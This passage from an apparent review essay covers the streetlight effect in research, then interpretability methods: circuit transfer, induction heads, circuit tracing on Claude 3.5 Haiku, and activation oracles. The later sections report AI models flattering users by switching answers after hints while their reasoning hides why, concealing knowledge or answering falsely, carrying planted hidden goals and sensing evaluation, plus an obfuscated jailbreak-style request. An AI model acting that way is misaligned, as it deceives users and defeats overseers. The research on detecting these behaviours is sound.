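Funders have tried to support research on neglected genes directly. In *Far away from the lamppost* (2018), Oprea, Jan and colleagues replied to Stoeger and colleagues by listing existing programmes, including an NIH programme that began in 2014 and an international effort to breed mice that each lack one gene. The mouse project had already investigated 47 percent of the 500 understudied genes listed by Stoeger's team. In *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues welcomed these programmes but said research still needed to broaden. Neither side showed how much the programmes had changed what other biologists study. Oprea and colleagues conceded that some programmes produce data and materials faster than researchers learn about them.

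Calling a grant exploratory doesn't seem to be enough to shift research toward less-studied genes either. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory or innovative research reproduced the usual imbalance, with 5 percent of genes accounting for half of the resulting papers.

A recent case is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. Determining a shape by experiment can take years and cost more than $100,000. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined about 570,000 proteins, using the 8 percent whose shapes had already been determined by experiment as a comparison group. After the release, basic research on the other proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to that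 group. Early drug research showed no such shift, perhaps because more basic work has to come first.

Mohnen and Gans (2026) found in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that AlphaFold2 had redirected experiments toward proteins closer to existing knowledge. Where its predictions were good, follow-up experiments on already-studied proteins rose by 64 percent. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's result, because Mohnen and Gans counted experiments that determine proteins' shapes, while Hill and Stein found an increase in papers about what proteins do. New data can therefore broaden one kind of research while narrowing another.

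### When partial data stop people from exploring

AlphaFold2 covered a huge number of proteins at once. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show that data on only one or two options can have the opposite effect.

Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and each researcher chooses one project in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. Researchers who choose the same project all get its full value. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that someone tried.

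If nobody knows anything at the start, every project has an average value of

0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6

The researchers lose nothing by spreading out, so they try all five projects and then switch to the best. At least one of the five is worth 15 about 67 percent of the time, and the best is worth 11.0 on average. Each researcher therefore gets an average total of 14.6 over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who tries an unknown project gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round (6 minus 3.6). The unknown project has a 20 percent chance of being worth 15, which would add 9 in the second round, so the average gain is 1.8. Because this is less than 2.4, everyone chooses the known project twice and gets 12. But all five researchers would have benefited from a discovery, so their combined average gain would have been 9 (five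 times 1.8), compared with a loss of 2.4 for the one who explored.

| | First round | Second round | Total per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| One project known to be worth 6, everyone chooses it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The same data, but four researchers agree to try the unknown projects | 4.1 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

The last row shows that accurate data are not harmful in themselves. The group does worse because each person leaves exploration to others. No one in the model has to prove anything, so this streetlight effect arises without any verification standard.

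Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, who played 720 rounds in groups of five. The projects were mountains that hid topazes, rubies or diamonds. When players were shown a ruby's location at the start, the share of the other mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower than in groups with no information. They also earned about 5 percent less, and in rounds with at least one diamond they were 56 percent less likely to find one. Showing players a topaz, the least valuable gem, made no clear difference.

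Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though players still explored less. Seeing a ruby made no difference when only one player could profit.

The team then looked for the same pattern in research on 5,519 diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and compared diseases by the most promising gene researchers had found by 2000. Diseases with a moderately promising gene were less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak ones. The difference is 11 percentage points in the detailed results but 16 in the abstract. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol, but researchers didn't identify the gene that causes the disease until 1999. They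 found the cause of Gardner syndrome, a bowel disorder with about as many papers but only weak early leads, in 1991.

Moderately promising genes might be more common in diseases that are harder to solve. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that biologists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on mice are cheaper. In some diseases, more of these shared genes happen to be moderately promising, and those diseases also had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. This is decent evidence of a causal effect, but the database's scores depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene that nobody studies can't count as a breakthrough, however important it is.

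### Climate and conflict

In 2018, Nature Climate Change published a review of 124 articles on whether climate change contributes to violent conflict. The articles mentioned Kenya and Sudan most often. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 came up almost three times as often as other countries, after allowing for differences such as population. None of the ten countries most exposed to climate change was among the ten most mentioned. Former British colonies also came up more often, possibly because they have better historical weather records. The review concluded that researchers choose countries partly for convenience, and that the field overstates the link between climate and conflict.

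The second conclusion drew several objections. In *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, Levy (2018) accepted that the choice of countries was somewhat biased but called the argument circular, since a more representative sample might show a stronger link. In *Comment in Nature*, Hsiang (2018) reprinted a letter written with Marshall Burke, which said that the review gave no evidence of biased results. In *Critique of conflict and climate analysis is oversimplified*, Gleick, Lewandowsky and Kelley (2018) compared studying conflicts to the way epidemiologists study disease outbreaks to find out what causes epidemics.

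Studying only places with conflict can't show how strongly drought is linked to war. Suppose researchers examine 15 countries at war and find that ten had a drought. If 40 countries had a drought and 40 didn't, war broke out in 25 percent of the first group and 12.5 percent of the second, so drought may double the risk. If 80 countries had a drought and 40 didn't, the rate is 12.5 percent in both groups and drought makes no difference. The 15 wars are the same in both cases, so researchers need data on the peaceful countries to tell which is true. Levy is therefore right that the bias could go either way.

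In *The Sophomore Curse*, Hendrix, who had refereed the review for the journal, defended most of it but did not think it undermined the evidence for a link. Statistical studies usually include periods without conflict in the same countries, so they are less vulnerable to this problem than studies of single wars. Hendrix attributed the streetlight effect to researchers' ordinary preference for places where they speak the language, the government doesn't interfere and they are reasonably safe. Such preferences can limit what a whole field knows even if every study in it is sound.

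A second count, *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* (Hendrix and Poinsatte, 2019), supported some of the review and contradicted the rest. It used Google Scholar to search leading journals and found that countries under more climate stress received more attention. It found weaker evidence that researchers favour countries at war, but even stronger evidence of a streetlight effect, in which researchers favour countries that are convenient to study. This preference for convenient countries is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation, and the claim that it has exaggerated the findings is the least supported.

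The same distinction applies to circuits. Wang and colleagues' description of the name movers in GPT-2 small can be accurate even if they chose the task for convenience. But researchers can't tell how many behaviours have a circuit if they publish only the behaviours for which they found one.

### Remedies that leave the standard of proof alone

In these fields, access, habit and an early start appear to be enough to concentrate research on a few subjects. Strict verification could still be an additional cause in interpretability. A chemical probe or a good weather record is convenient partly because it helps researchers produce the evidence that reviewers want, as computing power does in circuit research.

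This connection also suggests better tools as a remedy. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a diffuse project took 18 months under the strict standard, and crisp work yielded 7.5 times as many accepted results per month. If better tools cut the 18 months to nine, the ratio would fall to 3.75. A researcher who values a result on sycophancy five times as much as one on name movers would then go back to studying sycophancy, and reviewers would not have to accept weaker evidence.

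For sycophancy, useful tools might include matched prompts and a large collection of replies that people have already judged. Models with planted behaviours, like those in AuditBench, would also help. Nuclear receptor probes that performed poorly or weren't for sale seem to have attracted few researchers, which suggests that tools for studying sycophancy have to work well and be easy to obtain.

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", or data that cover the whole range of options. In interpretability, someone could use the fast approximate search methods to look for circuits behind a hundred behaviours and publish all the results, including the failures. Such a survey would be weak evidence about any one circuit, but it would help people choose where to run the slower tests. AlphaFold2 gives some reason to think that weak data need not displace strong evidence. Its predicted protein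 shapes are weaker evidence than experiments, but Hill and Stein found that biologists went on determining shapes by experiment at almost the same rate.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest that organisations sometimes hold back early results so that people keep exploring. Withholding results seems a poor fit for a field that already has trouble comparing its findings. The example with five projects also shows that researchers can do better by sharing the data and dividing up the unknown options.

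New tools, however, can also draw research toward whatever they make easy to study. If the first good dataset on sycophancy covers only cases where models give in on factual questions, researchers may settle for it and not study flattery. Funders would do better to pay for several datasets at once, each for a different kind of sycophancy.

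## Whether results from small models carry over

A field loses little by concentrating on convenient cases if what researchers learn from them holds elsewhere. Several things could carry over from the name task to larger models and messier behaviours: the algorithm, the kinds of heads that carry it out, the methods that found them, or only the warnings about how those methods fail. So far, the methods and warnings have carried over better than the descriptions of particular mechanisms.

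### One algorithm, changing heads

Pythia is a family of language models that share a design and training data but differ in size. Its developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used these snapshots to follow the circuits for four simple tasks, including the name task and the year comparison, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

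The heads responsible for a step often changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. The algorithm for the name task changed much less. Tigges and colleagues split it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it, and copying the other name. They used patching to measure how much of each step's effect came from the expected heads. Once the circuit had formed, those heads generally accounted for more than 50 percent of each step's effect, and more than 70 percent for the last step, in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

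Some details changed between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer by lowering the score of "Mary", but similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of "John". Someone who applied the GPT-2 account to Pythia without checking would have mistaken the effect of these heads, even though the algorithm was the same.

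This is good evidence that a simple algorithm can recur across a twentyfold range of sizes. But Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can already do and that larger models did no better, so one would most expect the algorithm to stay the same on these tasks. They say that harder tasks may show different trends. They also found the circuits with fast approximations and did not run the name-mover study's completeness test, which they say researchers seldom use because it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

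Models with different designs may share less. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits for the same tasks in differently designed models of about one billion parameters. If this is also true of the largest models, a circuit from Llama 3 70B won't describe Claude or GPT-4, and researchers will have to analyse each model separately.

### Mapping a circuit from a small model to a large one

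A more practical test is whether a small model's circuit helps researchers find the one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, first score how important each component of the small model is for a task. They then multiply this list of scores, *s*, by a learned grid of numbers, *W*, to predict the scores of the larger model's components:

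predicted scores = *sW*

To learn *W*, they mix the larger model's activations from a normal prompt and an altered one, using more of the normal activation for components with higher predicted scores. They adjust *W* to keep as few components as possible while the model still gives its usual answers. The hardest test uses a task they left out when learning *W*.

They scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, the first of MIB's two measures. Circuits mapped from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion averaged 0.44 on left-out tasks, compared with 0.38 for a direct search of the larger model and 0.25 for a random mapping. Shuffling the small model's scores usually made the result much worse, so those scores contained useful information.

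Larger gaps and another model family gave weaker results. The table shows the best mapped circuit for the multiple-choice questions about colours:

| Small and larger model | Random mapping | Mapped circuit | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
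| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

Shao and colleagues divide the mapped score by the direct one and report 50 percent recovery for the step from 1 to 8 billion parameters. This overstates the recovery, because a random mapping already scores 0.25. The mapped circuit achieved about a third of the possible gain above that baseline, and about 6 percent for the smallest pair of Qwen models.

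The first row is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The mapped circuits scored about the same on the 3B and 8B Llama models, but the direct search did unusually badly on the 3B model, which largely explains why transfer there appears perfect. The test set had only 50 questions. A small model's circuit seems to be a useful hint about where to look in a slightly larger related model, but not a good substitute for searching that model directly.

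### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the best-known mechanism that researchers first worked out in very small models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied networks with one to three layers and found that these heads formed just as the networks got better at using earlier text. Removing the heads made the networks worse at this. Larger models have induction heads too, and in most of the Pythia models they appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size.

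Many researchers went further and treated induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts in which the examples' answers were shuffled, and replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with unshuffled answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head was supplying information about the task.

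Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removed some heads that behaved like function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage to few-shot learning as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did a lot of damage, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

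Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure misled people about large models more than the use of small models did. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do affect that difference in larger models, whereas function-vector heads mostly affect few-shot accuracy. Researchers had called both measures "in-context learning" and assumed they were the same thing, a mistake they could have made with models of any size.

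Newer results are consistent with this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same division of labour in three models, two of which have less common designs and relied more on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, on artificial sequences full of repeated patterns, removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still beat chance. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads, separate from ordinary induction heads, that do something like induction on abstract patterns instead of particular words.

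The small models were still useful for understanding the large ones, because the early work on them led researchers to look for induction heads. During training, many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse in the models they studied. They suspect that the simpler mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one.

### Other sentences in the same model

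A circuit can also fail to carry over to a different version of the same task in the same network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks. For the name task, they changed the number of people or switched from active to passive sentences, among other things. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested whether each circuit explained a related variant as well as that variant's own circuit did, allowing for differences that could be noise.

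| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A failure in one direction doesn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. The box task also supplied 101 of the 136 comparisons, so the overall rate mostly describes that task. Still, the name task did no better, and in four pairs neither circuit explained the other variant. The circuit in the original study may therefore not cover sentences with three people.

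Another experiment shows why the usual tests miss this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the mixed circuit had apparently combined two mechanisms, which its high scores did not reveal.

This matters more for sycophancy than for either of those tasks. Models' scores on different kinds of sycophancy correlate weakly, so a dataset that mixes flattery, political agreement and giving in on facts could easily produce one faithful circuit made of unrelated parts. To guard against this, Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group, treating the groups as hypotheses to test. This makes verification more demanding, but it should be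 especially useful for loosely defined behaviours.

Deliberately difficult examples can cause trouble as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that circuits generalise poorly to such examples.

### How circuit tracing reaches a production model

Researchers at Anthropic instead built a method that works directly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and accepted weaker verification in return. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests of it on both Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model.

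The method starts with the MLP layers. Their neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, so the team trains a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying the activations it reads, it predicts what the MLP layers will output. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones:

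ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k ≤ ℓ</sub> W<sub>k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>

Here ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the predicted output of layer ℓ, a<sub>k</sub> is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W<sub>k→ℓ</sub> holds the learned weights from those features to layer ℓ. Training minimises both prediction error and the number of features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

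Swapping the MLP layers for these predictions gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But errors still build up from layer to layer.

To explain a particular answer, the team therefore makes a local replacement model for one prompt. The team adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and freezes the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

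With the attention patterns frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature *s* contributes its activation times a fixed weight:

contribution of *s* to *t* = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2, and its weight to a feature for "say a word starting with D" is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that second feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program prunes the graph, typically removing about 90 percent of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20 percent. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

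### What the interventions check

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tests it by changing features in the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the approximate size of the sum and others work out its last digit. The researchers reversed the activation of the features for a number ending in 6. The last-digit features weakened, the approximate-size features mostly didn't change, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

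These tests are causal but lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, froze the attention patterns, and tried several ranges of layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. They mostly checked whether an effect went in the predicted direction. They chose not to measure whether the highlighted part of a graph is enough to reproduce the behaviour, which is roughly what a faithfulness test measures. Their reason was that these simplified diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

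Broader checks gave mixed results. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first. Changes to the replacement model and to the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged in later layers. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

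Anthropic's researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlight are successes. They were judging their own method, but the figure is more informative than what most circuit studies report because it includes the failures. They also acknowledge that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

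One of those failures involves induction heads, the mechanism that researchers had explained in two-layer networks. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, because the method doesn't explain the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues admit that one could see this as a step backward. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. In this case, knowing the mechanism from small models helped show what the method for large models was missing.

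Addition provided another check, because the team could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that some of its earlier labels, which were based on ordinary text, were wrong. For example, it had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually detected a 6 and a 9 to be added. The researchers expected such mistakes to be much worse for features related to refusal, which come in dozens of similar versions and have no table of right answers. This is a good reason to include a task with clear right answers in any project on a diffuse behaviour, since it shows how far to trust the labels.

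Other groups can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a free library for models that anyone can download. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other groups. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the method but suggests that different transcoders may break the same mechanism into different parts.

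Anthropic also labels some of its work as weaker evidence. It asks readers of *Circuits Updates* (2026) to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Early findings can then circulate without readers mistaking them for verified mechanisms.

### Invented answers and refusal

Researchers have used circuit tracing to study behaviours that matter for safety, including why Haiku sometimes invents facts. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" and found that features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain an invented answer, researchers therefore need to find out what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

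A standard graph would not have shown this, because it includes only active features, and here it matters that some features are inactive. The researchers found it by comparing matched prompts, as people do in the name task. A technique that seems suited to tidy tasks was therefore useful for a much less tidy behaviour, although the researchers still had to reduce that behaviour to whether a model knows a name.

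The results for refusal were less encouraging. For ordinary harmful requests, the team could see features for particular kinds of harm feeding into a general feature for harmful requests. The team then asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like this. Such gaps are a serious problem for a safety tool because attackers write unusual prompts on purpose.

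### Sycophancy and activation oracles

Research on sycophancy borrowed more directly from work on small models. It used activation patching, as the name-mover study did, to get causal evidence that a few attention heads make models give in to users on factual questions. The method carried over well, although the name movers don't help explain sycophancy.

An activation oracle, a newer kind of tool, is a copy of a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, such as "What is this model's hidden goal?" *Activation Oracles* reported that these tools could recover secret words and concealed objectives, and that they matched or beat specialised tools on most of the tasks tested. If this held up generally, people could investigate a diffuse behaviour by asking about it, without needing a circuit or a well-defined task.

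*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that the oracles often didn't work well on these tasks. The main problem is what the paper calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of guessing the words around an activation, so it may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. Its answer can then be correct without revealing anything a person couldn't have learned by reading the conversation.

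The sycophancy test was meant to rule this out. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the same work, reports that the researchers gathered about 200 prompts on which Qwen 3 32B switched from one answer to another after the user hinted at a preference. The model's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. This way of measuring sycophancy doesn't require a right answer, because it depends only on whether the hint changes the model's choice.

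The researchers then asked the oracle about ten replies with a hint and ten without. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few replies, the standard error is about 0.13, so that result is consistent with guessing. A simple probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training examples. The two groups of replies also gave different answers, A without the hint and B with it, so the probe might have detected the answer rather than the sycophancy. The test is too small, and too easy to pass without detecting sycophancy, to support a firm conclusion about either tool, but it gives no reason to trust the oracle.

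A cleaner test used identical text in different contexts. The researchers gave the model maths problems that were either complete or missing a key number, and picked out 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning in both cases. If the oracle could detect from the activations whether something was missing, it should have classified the two cases differently. It gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing information.

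Concealed knowledge is closer to deception. Qwen 3 has learned facts about topics that the Chinese government censors, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle's answers correctly indicated that the model was hiding something on these topics, but the oracle was itself a copy of Qwen 3 and had learned the same facts. It sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. The oracle's correct answers are therefore not good evidence that it read the concealed knowledge from the activations.

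Oracles did better on some other tests. When researchers steered a model slightly toward talking like a pirate, oracles detected it before the model's text changed. In a multiple-choice test about why a model was changing its approach, the oracle got 66 percent right and a model that read only the text got 47 percent, but the test had 15 questions, so the gap was about three answers. The researchers think the problems are fixable. They worked under Nanda and Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team, whose pragmatic approach seems to favour tools like this.

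The controls that exposed oracles' faults follow the same logic as activation patching, although oracles did not come from research on toy models. Researchers hold the text fixed while changing the internal state, or remove the activations to see whether the answer depends on them. Barez and colleagues call shortcuts like text inversion "severe and prevalent" in existing tools of this kind. The first tests missed these failures because they did not require such controls, and requiring them did not force researchers to return to GPT-2 small.

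*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest reductions in oracles' vagueness and hallucination, and recommends test questions that a good oracle should be able to answer but that a model reading only the text would find hard. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models trained to use a secret word without revealing it. It found, however, that further training on activations from such models can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it should report.

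Researchers continue to use oracles on difficult questions. In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used an oracle trained with the original recipe to ask, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers put the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. This corrects for that bias but doesn't rule out text inversion, since an oracle could identify a test from the prompt's wording. With a model that has planted awareness, researchers can run a stricter check by giving the same prompt to that model and the one it was trained from, and seeing whether the oracle's answer changes.
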